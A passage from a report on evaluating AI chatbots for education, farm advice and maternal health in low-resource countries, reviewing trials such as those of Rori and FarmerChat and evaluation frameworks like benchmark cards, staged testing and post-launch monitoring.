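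The trial's main weakness is that many students missed the final test. Only 64% of those who won a place took it, and 50% of the others did. De Simone and colleagues report that the effect remains positive and significant even in a worst case, where they remove the highest-scoring winners until the two shares match. This is surprising because, if scores follow a bell curve, removing the top 22% of the winners who took the test would lower their average by about 0.38 SD, which is more than the effect itself. The size of the gain is therefore less certain than the headline figure suggests. Leaving out one large school also cuts the effect on the overall test, which included questions about AI and digital skills, from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.

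### Would the school results survive without the support?

Two other African trials reported gains. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's test of a tutoring feature in its Gemini model. *Experimental Evidence on the Impact of an AI-Math Tutor in Ghana* (2024) describes a trial of Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp.

| | Nigeria | Sierra Leone | Ghana |
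|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | English | Maths | Maths |
| Students at the start | 1,328 | 1,763 | 637 |
| Length | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 months |
| Gain | 0.24 SD | 0.26 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Support | Teachers, training, computer rooms, routers, monitors | Teacher-led lessons, help from the education ministry | A phone for an hour a week, supervised study time |

These results are good evidence that a language model can help students learn in a low-resource setting. The Nigerian sessions succeeded despite frequent power cuts and lost connections, so an evaluator who assumed the tool needed a steady network would have been too pessimistic. But the researchers had chosen schools with computer rooms, and monitors reported problems as they arose. Even with this support, many students struggled to create accounts in the first weeks. A school without it might have given up before the benefits appeared.

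The Nigerian trial also can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the extra teaching time. Students who won a place were offered 18 more hours of supervised English than the others. De Simone and colleagues argue that extra time with a teacher usually achieves little in groups of about 30, so the combination of teacher and chatbot probably mattered. They suggest that a future trial include a group tutored by teachers alone, which would show how much the chatbot adds.

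Evidence from the United States suggests that giving students only a login achieves much less. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied the AI tutor Khanmigo in Tennessee schools for two years and concluded that the main obstacle was getting students to use it. In Benin City, a fixed timetable and a teacher in the room helped get students to use the tutor, but they still missed 28% of sessions on average.

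The instructions given to the model may matter too. De Simone and colleagues cite a Turkish trial as evidence that students can learn less if they rely too heavily on a chatbot, and that a tutoring prompt reduces this risk. But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such trials, includes an experiment in which unrestricted AI raised scores on a later unaided exam by 0.34 SD. The restricted version raised them by only 0.13 SD, an increase that could be due to chance. So a ministry can't assume that a model that withholds answers will teach better.

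In Nigeria, students with higher marks at the start gained more, as did those from better-off homes. Many of the poorer students had rarely used a computer before. The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) reports that the strongest students gained most there too. *Verified, not generated* (2026) offers one explanation. It calls the work of deciding what to make of AI material the *judgement burden*, and if students carry this burden themselves, AI should help the stronger ones most. This explanation also fits the results for Kenyan business owners. Toyama's theory of technology as an amplifier predicts unequal gains too, but it doesn't easily explain why weaker businesses lost money.

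J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a plan for a larger trial of Rori in many kinds of Ghanaian schools. The trial should show how widely the earlier Ghanaian result holds.

### What is known about FarmerChat

FarmerChat, Digital Green's advice app, has far more users than any of these school programmes. The research firm 60 Decibels phoned 450 users in Kenya for its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). The table combines the study's results with usage figures from Devex's *AI for agriculture*.

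| Type of evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Usage, all countries | Over 1 million downloads and 10 million questions |
| Satisfaction | 67% very likely to recommend the app |
| Reported use of advice | 7 in 10 applied some in the past 30 days |
| Reported actions checked against the app's advice | 49% matched fully or partly |
| Reported results | 78% had a "much better" season |
| Yield or income compared with a control group | No results yet |

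The fourth row is the most informative. Interviewers asked farmers what they had done after their latest question, and the researchers later compared the answer with the app's actual reply. During the call, the interviewer had only the farmer's question, so could not prompt the farmer with the app's advice. This method is better than asking whether the advice was useful. But a match doesn't show that the app caused the action, since a maize farmer might have applied fertiliser anyway, and good rain could explain a better season. Only a comparison with similar farmers who don't have the app can separate its effect from these other causes.

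The survey also provides little information about the farmers the app is meant to help most. Of those interviewed, 51% had been to university or polytechnic and only 1% had no schooling. When asked which features were most useful, 80% chose typed search and 19% chose voice. Some complained that they couldn't use the app when they ran out of data.

The results from India are of the same kind. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* cites a 2025 survey in which 70% of farmers had applied the advice within 30 days. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes newer tests with farmers in India and Kenya, run with the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). The official results are still to come, but early observations suggest that voice is especially important for people with less schooling, and that women benefit when other users help them get started.

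Support from people may also be essential to FarmerChat. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, the first Indian rollout went through more than 5,000 government farm advisers, who already visited the villages and were trusted by farmers. Use might be much lower in a district without such advisers.

A trial in Kenya should provide the missing comparison. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a study of 3,000 farmers in 600 villages. In half the villages, farmers get help installing the FarmerChat app and writing questions. The study will measure farming practices, production and income over two seasons and is due to end in March 2027. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the team added a test of the support itself in April 2026. Of the 300 villages with FarmerChat, 100 will get extra introductory sessions, 100 will get meetings where users share experiences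 and give feedback, and 100 will get neither. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* describes a 317-village trial that began introducing the app in June 2026.

Until then, the best guide is research on simpler services. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested voice advice by phone with 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha, India. Farmers' knowledge and practices improved significantly, but rice yields rose only modestly. If FarmerChat follows the same pattern, its effect on harvests will be much smaller than you might expect from the satisfaction figures.

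*Impacts of personalized picture-based crop advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) found that tailored advice did not significantly improve farming results compared with generic advice in India and Kenya. Tailoring advice to each farm is one possible advantage of chatbots over recorded messages, but good tailoring may require more information than a smallholder can supply. *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?*, from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, reports that a plot managed by ChatGPT finished in the top third of a Nebraska farm competition. Researchers had given ChatGPT the plot's soil data, weather and past results.

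### Better than an expert, or better than nothing?

Evaluators often grade a model's answers against an expert's, but most small farmers can't consult an expert. Pethe (2026) reports in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* that government advisers reach only 10% of farming households in India, and that Kenya has about one adviser for every 5,000 farmers. Many farmers instead ask a shopkeeper who profits from selling them sprays.

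Suppose an agronomist is right 95% of the time, a chatbot 75%, a shopkeeper 60% and a farmer alone 50%. Suppose also that without the chatbot, 10% of farmers would see an agronomist, 30% would ask a shopkeeper and 60% would decide alone, so they would be right 57.5% of the time on average. The chatbot would raise that by 17.5 percentage points, even though it is 20 points less accurate than the agronomist.

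The school trials support this argument. In Ghana, good human tutors are scarce and expensive, so the realistic alternative to Rori was usually no tutor. In Nigeria, the trainers warned teachers that Copilot could make things up, and students in the programme still learned more than those outside it. In Sierra Leone, the chatbot for teachers used far less data than web search and was inaccurate less often. A test that compared any of these tools only with a skilled teacher would have understated its value.

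But a tool can do harm even when the alternative is poor. In the Kenya trial, the weaker business owners had almost no other help, and they still did worse with the adviser than without it.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much mistakes cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that a right decision earns a farmer $20. A wrong decision made alone loses $10, because familiar methods rarely go badly wrong. A wrong decision made with the chatbot loses $100 on average, because it sometimes recommends an unfamiliar chemical. If farmers are right 50% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the chatbot, as before, they gain an average of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = $5 per decision alone, but lose $10 with the chatbot (0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −10). The chatbot is the better choice only if its average mistake costs less than $40. TechSpot's *Farmer trusted AI after it gave good advice* (2026) reports that a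 67-year-old farmer in China lost 25 acres of crops after following advice on weedkillers from a chatbot he trusted because its earlier advice had been good.

Even a large trial can miss such losses if they are rare. About 1,500 farmers in the Kenyan trial will have FarmerChat. If it caused a disaster for 1 user in 500, there would still be a 5% chance that none of those farmers would be affected. Among a million users, the same rate would mean 2,000 disasters. Digital Green therefore also needs a way for farmers to report serious harm, however good the average result is.

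Correct advice can be useless too. Pethe describes a farmer whose app identifies a pest and recommends a spray she can't afford. An expert might give that answer full marks, even though a neighbour who knew a cheaper remedy would be more help. Björkegren and Blumenstock (2023), in *Technology for Development*, similarly warn that models may suggest digital whiteboards to schools that can't buy them.

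For a government or charity, the alternative also includes whatever else the money could buy. The Nigerian programme cost about $48 per student, which might have paid for another kind of tutoring. Before FarmerChat, Digital Green showed farmers videos of other farmers at work. Pethe puts the cost of the videos at about $3.50 for each farmer who adopted a new practice, compared with $35 for ordinary advisory visits. FarmerChat could be better than having no adviser and still be a worse use of money than the videos.

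## How can an evaluation state and test its own assumptions?

In the Oxford trial and the Thai eye clinics, failed assumptions became apparent only when people used the models. Several groups have since proposed that evaluators write down such assumptions before a launch and test the doubtful ones.

### Cards and staged testing

Raman and colleagues propose a form called a *BenchmarkCard*. The designers of a benchmark fill in one part with facts about their test. Anyone planning to use a model then adds whether each fact holds in their own setting. For the Oxford study's test of models working alone, the card comes out roughly like this:

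| Question | Type | In the test | Does it hold for patients at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Task | Doctors | No, patients write their own |
| Do they contain all the necessary facts? | Task | Yes | Partly, because patients leave things out |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | Task | One message | No |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No, the patient decides |
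| What counts as success? | Outcome | The model picks the right answer | No, success depends on what the patient does |

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) had already used the name for a more general form, which covers a benchmark's purpose, data, scoring and limitations. Raman and colleagues' version adds the user's own assessment and the labels "task" and "outcome", which show whether a better benchmark could settle a doubt. But neither Sokol's template nor Raman's example cards have a field for phones, networks or nearby clinics, so a buyer could complete a card and overlook that half the intended users have no phone signal.

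The card is the starting point for what Raman and colleagues call *staged evaluation*, which has five steps:

1. Compare the card with the deployment setting.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions, such as a sample of real messages.
3. Score the model on those data, and improve it where its performance falls most.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by how much they matter and how little evidence there is about them.
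5. Test the most important ones with a behavioural study or a randomised trial.

Testing the assumptions in the Oxford case would mean running the models on patients' own messages and conversations, then measuring how often patients follow the advice. If they nearly always did, measuring the quality of the advice would be enough. A developer can also change the service so that an assumption holds, for instance by sending patients a reminder of what the model recommended.

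Raman and colleagues go too far in saying that practitioners can safely deploy the model once the remaining gaps are small enough. A small gap only means that the benchmark score carries over to deployment. The Oxford models often chose the wrong level of care even when working alone, so a service that matched their score exactly would still give many patients the wrong advice.

### Testing the whole system under bad conditions

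Phones and networks get much more attention in a standard from Wadhwani AI, a non-profit that develops AI for public health in India. Pant, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts*, argue that evaluators should test everything between the user and the result, including the microphone, the search system and whatever happens when the network fails. They want results for three layers:

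- components: how well each part works, such as the word error rate of the speech recogniser
- workflow: whether users complete the task, and how often they have to repeat themselves
- operating conditions: how far performance falls with noise, a weak signal or a cheaper phone

Testing one component isn't enough to judge a whole system. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for maternal health in India, with one safety check that reads the question and another that reads the drafted answer. In 450 test runs, the system told users to seek prompt care 263 times, but only 103 of those decisions came from the check on the question. Anyone who tested only that check would have thought the system much less safe than it was.

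Pant and colleagues also ask for separate results under reference (normal), stressed and severe conditions. A buyer can then weight the results by how common each condition is where the system will be used. In an invented example, chatbot A is right 90% of the time in reference conditions, 70% under stress and 30% in severe conditions, while chatbot B is right 82%, 76% and 60% of the time. In a town where those conditions apply to 80%, 15% and 5% of questions, A is right 84% of the time and B 80%. In a district where the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%, A drops to 64% and B to 73%, so B is the better choice there.

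This works only if developers mean the same thing by "severe", but the standard doesn't define how weak a network or how noisy a room has to be to count as severe. Its one-page card for buyers has fields for reference and stressed results but none for severe ones. The card does include the worst result for any site or group of users, what the system does when it fails, and whether the evidence comes from a laboratory, a pilot or several sites.

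### Four levels, and the people who never touch the tool

A system can work well under all these conditions without improving anyone's health. The Center for Global Development's *An AI Evaluation Framework for the Development Sector*, which the think tank produced with the research network J-PAL and the funder The Agency Fund, therefore divides evaluation into four levels:

1. Model: does the AI behave as intended?
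2. Product: do people use it and come back?
3. User: does it change what people think, feel or do?
4. Impact: does it improve health, income or learning, compared with what would have happened without it?

An AI helpline for pregnant women would first have to distinguish medical questions from small talk and answer the medical questions accurately. Funders should ask for evidence that it can do both before they demand an impact trial, since an unreliable or unused helpline is unlikely to save lives.

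The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sets a minimum for each level. For the model, the minimum is 30 to 50 realistic questions, expert review of the answers, and at least one measure of safety. A set this small is affordable, but like the first 100 patients in the Utah acne pilot, it can easily miss a rare but dangerous mistake.

At minimum, evaluating the product means counting how many people use it once and how many use it repeatedly. The playbook links each action to a unique user ID, which doesn't distinguish people who share a phone. If three sisters each try the helpline once from the same number and never return, the log records one repeat user.

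The original framework followed the user from first contact to changed behaviour. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* points out that this leaves out people who never use the tool. A midwife may use an AI risk score perfectly and refer the right women, but those women won't benefit if they have no transport or the hospital is full. IDinsight recommends a *process evaluation*, which uses interviews, observation and routine records to check whether everyone involved is doing what the programme requires. Its results should be satisfactory before an impact trial begins.

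IDinsight cites oral rehydration, a salt and sugar solution for diarrhoea, as a precedent. The solution worked, but its use spread slowly because clinics preferred drips, mothers wanted to stop the diarrhoea rather than replace fluids, and distribution was weak. The rollout succeeded after programmes trained mothers and community health workers to make the solution themselves. The 2026 playbook now includes process evaluations, which can take place at any level. Of these methods, process evaluations best suit assumptions about institutional backstops.

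Organisations rarely work through the levels in order. Fuletra and You (2026), in *How AI evaluation works in practice*, interviewed teams building AI for health, justice and public services, and found that they start with whatever worries them most. Cliniva, a women's health provider, gave users an early WhatsApp chatbot to see whether they liked it before rigorously testing its answers. Intelehealth, which supports telemedicine doctors, uses how much doctors have to edit the AI's suggestions as a sign of its quality and safety. Most teams measured impact with proxies, such as whether patients took their medicine.

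Starting with the biggest worry makes sense when money is short. Cliniva's order suits a product whose main risk is that nobody wants it, but a chatbot that handles emergencies in pregnancy could hurt its first testers.

### A pregnancy chatbot on shared phones

Suppose a charity wants to offer pregnancy advice by text message in a rural Kenyan district. Its model did well on exam questions written in English, but the women will mostly write in Swahili. Many will borrow a relative's phone, and the nearest clinic is an hour's walk away. The charity could list its assumptions as in the table below. The limits in the fourth column are invented, and a real charity should set its own before seeing any results.

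| Assumption | Does it hold? | Cheapest test | Result that stops the launch | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic can treat her | Only by day | Phone every clinic, day and night, for a week | None within reach takes emergencies at night | Outcomes |
| The reply arrives quickly | Not always | Send 300 texts to basic phones around the district | Over 5% take more than ten minutes | Outcomes |
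| Her message is clear and complete | Often not | Score the chatbot on real messages, including 100 emergencies | It misses more than 5 | Conversation |
| Each number belongs to one woman | No | Have two testers take turns on one number | Any urgent advice uses the wrong woman's details | Conversation |
| She can write freely | Not on a monitored phone | Interview 30 women alone about who reads their messages | Any expects violence if a relative sees one | Behaviour |
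| She understands the reply | Not if she reads little | Show 40 women a warning and ask what they would do | More than 2 would stay at home | Behaviour |
| She goes to the clinic | Unknown | Run a small pilot in which nurses follow up each referral | Fewer than half go | Behaviour |

The charity would do better to check the clinics first, although staged evaluation would begin with the two conversation rows. A week of phone calls costs very little and could show that the most important advice is useless at night. The charity would then have to arrange transport or an on-call nurse before spending anything on labelling messages.

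The number of emergencies in the message test matters more than the number of messages. If the test includes 30 emergencies and the chatbot catches them all, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. If the test includes 100 and it catches them all, the rate is probably below 3%.

The test in which two people share one phone number could expose a serious error. When the Indian non-profit Noora Health sorts messages, it treats a baby moving less as an emergency in the last two trimesters but not in the first. Suppose a chatbot with similar rules has stored the due date of a woman who is two months pregnant. If her sister-in-law, who is eight months pregnant, borrows the phone and reports that the baby has stopped moving, the chatbot could treat the message as routine.

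Earlier research can help fill in the table, but it needs careful interpretation. *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior*, a study of a Kenyan text service, mentions that only a small percentage of women enrolled with a partner's or neighbour's phone. That figure leaves out women who didn't enrol because they had no phone of their own. Literacy is a bigger concern in some districts. In *Assessing Mobile Phone Access and Perceptions for Texting-Based mHealth Interventions*, a 2014–15 survey, 88 of 180 people at clinics in remote northern Kenya had no formal education.

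The evidence for the last row is the least encouraging. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of PROMPTS, the text service for mothers, with 6,139 women at 40 health facilities. Women at facilities that offered it knew slightly more and were slightly better prepared for birth, with gains of 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations on five of six measures. The effect on the sixth measure, whether women sought care for danger signs, was too small to distinguish from zero. The charity therefore can't assume that a correct warning will get women to a clinic.

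The follow-up also needs planning, because a nurse who calls a shared number and asks for a pregnant woman by name may reveal something the woman has kept from her family. The pilot should let each woman choose a safe time to talk or meet the nurse at the clinic instead.

### Too many settings and too little money

Seven languages, three levels of signal, private or shared phones, and clinics near or far already make 84 combinations. Nobody could test them all, but most assumptions depend on only one or two of these features. Text delivery depends on the network, not the message's subject, so a farm-advice service could reuse the charity's delivery results. Raman and colleagues suggest a public database of trials and tested assumptions, like clinical trial registries, where evaluators could look for such evidence.

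Evidence about people is harder to reuse, even for the same service in the same country. In the trial by Vatsa and colleagues, about 85% of women at the facilities offering PROMPTS said they had taken it up. *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool* (Ochieng’, Hariharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 45% of women surveyed in two informal settlements in Nairobi were enrolled. The trial included only women with access to a phone, and its staff invited them in person. Uptake at a new site without those staff should be closer to 45%.

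Buyers can at least ask where a tool was tested. Brian Gillo, writing for the Global Center on AI Governance, argues that governments should require results from comparable environments before they buy an AI system. A ministry choosing a tool to predict crop stress could ask whether anyone had tried it where weather stations are sparse, and whether it improved field officers' decisions.

Finding the resources to test assumptions is a harder problem. Raman and colleagues reply that checking task assumptions takes only a few samples, and that expert knowledge can settle some other assumptions. But even large services can struggle to get good samples. Noora Health receives over 50,000 medical questions a month, yet Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, had only 769 labelled messages to develop and test their system. Noora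 Health's clinicians had little time to spare, and government agreements barred the team from sending patient data to labelling companies.

There is also no accepted budget for a small organisation to aim at. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* notes that funders and developers still disagree about what resources evaluation requires. A small charity can best protect itself by running the cheapest decisive tests first and stopping when one fails. It can leave a trial of health outcomes, which may need tens of thousands of patients, to a group of organisations working together.

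### Who fills in the card?

A developer who wants to sell a tool has a reason to describe its test favourably. Raman and colleagues' card limits this by having the designers supply only facts and leaving the judgement to whoever will use the model. The Wadhwani AI card also contains a rollout recommendation, from "not ready" to "scale candidate", which the seller shouldn't write.

Cards can also be wrong by accident. Sokol and colleagues had a language model draft cards for 100 benchmarks from the published papers, then asked the benchmarks' authors to check them. Only 10 of the 25 responses said the card was correct or needed only minor changes. People who know a benchmark well therefore have to check its card, but they also have a stake in the benchmark. An outsider could repeat a few of the tests, for example by texting a chatbot from a borrowed phone, which costs almost nothing. Sokol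 and colleagues suggest reviewing changes to cards, but acknowledge that nobody is clearly responsible for keeping cards up to date.

### When the model changes faster than the trial

Vatsa and colleagues finished their surveys in August 2022 and published the results in February 2025. ChatGPT was released between those dates, so a developer could reasonably say that the results describe a service that no longer exists.

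IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends running an impact trial to establish a baseline. As the product changes, the team can compare versions by giving them to different users at random (an A/B test), using proxy outcomes where necessary. The team repeats the full trial when the product, its users or their circumstances have changed enough. The report also advises freezing the model during a trial or allowing only a few recorded versions, though participants then have to wait for improvements.

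Many of the results also still apply when the developer installs a new version of the model. In the charity's table, these include the clinic's hours, the speed of text messages and the sharing of phones. The conversation tests need repeating, but software can resend the stored messages, and experts only have to review the answers that changed.

Proxies are the weak part of this plan. In the Kenyan business trial, usage data did not show that weaker owners were losing money, so an A/B test that measured only usage could lead developers to choose a more harmful version.

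Monitoring after launch can reveal problems that an initial test missed, as it did at Noora Health. Its first tool for spotting emergencies was a language model with a list of danger signs. The results on that test were promising, so the team put the tool into use and let nurses override its mistakes. False alarms soon became a burden. On a later test with 427 real messages, the tool caught only 56.5% of the emergencies.

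In June 2026 the team replaced it with a system in which the model extracts the symptoms, and fixed rules written by clinicians then determine whether those symptoms indicate an emergency. The new system caught 81.0% of emergencies on the same test. A model given the rules as instructions did about equally well, so most of the gain came from writing down how clinicians decide. Nurses continue to answer the messages themselves because the new system still missed almost one emergency in five.

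Live monitoring has its own assumptions. In live use, nurses marked 17.8% of the new system's alerts as false alarms, compared with 38% on the test. The live messages may be easier, since the system flagged only 18.7% of all of them, but about 26% of the non-emergencies alone in the test. Busy nurses may also leave some mistakes uncorrected, and Jagga and colleagues plan to check how accurate the nurses' overrides are. If a service answers most questions automatically, as PROMPTS did with about 86% of them, nobody sees most replies before they go out, so staff would need to read a random sample.

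### Has any of this improved a decision?

No study seems to show that a benchmark card, the Wadhwani AI standard or the four-level framework led anyone to a better decision about deployment. Raman and colleagues say that their cards have not been validated, and Pant and colleagues say that their framework still needs pilots. Sokol and colleagues interviewed ten people, eight of them doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Most of the ten liked the cards, but the study didn't measure whether the cards helped them choose better benchmarks.

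FarmerChat is the most detailed example of the four levels in use. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* reports that removing a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21%, and that farmers asked 31% more questions when a phone company waived their data charges. Both changes were useful, but ordinary product testing might have led to them without the framework. Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote the account, and results from the trials measuring farming outcomes are not yet available.

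At least one impact trial has influenced a large decision. The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo tested Letrus, an AI platform that gives students feedback on their essays, and expanded it statewide after a randomised evaluation found higher scores on national writing tests. This example supports the fourth level of the framework, but randomised trials are much older than the framework and don't depend on it.

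Testing in layers has also exposed faults in MATRI. Jha and colleagues found that its emergency messages existed only in English, so they had reason to prepare local versions for deployment. On a test of emergencies that needed immediate care, MATRI missed none in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. The language model that graded its answers also had a hidden assumption. It marked India-specific medical guidelines as errors and at first agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. Giving it the source documents raised agreement substantially.

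MATRI's randomised pilot has so far measured only engagement. Users assigned to MATRI sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages as those assigned to the older system, but this doesn't show that they or their babies were healthier.

Researchers could test fairly easily whether the cards themselves help, by asking health officials to choose between tools that field trials have already compared, without telling them the results. Half the officials would get only the benchmark scores, and the other half would also get completed cards. If the cards work, more of the officials who got them should pick the tool that did better in the field.
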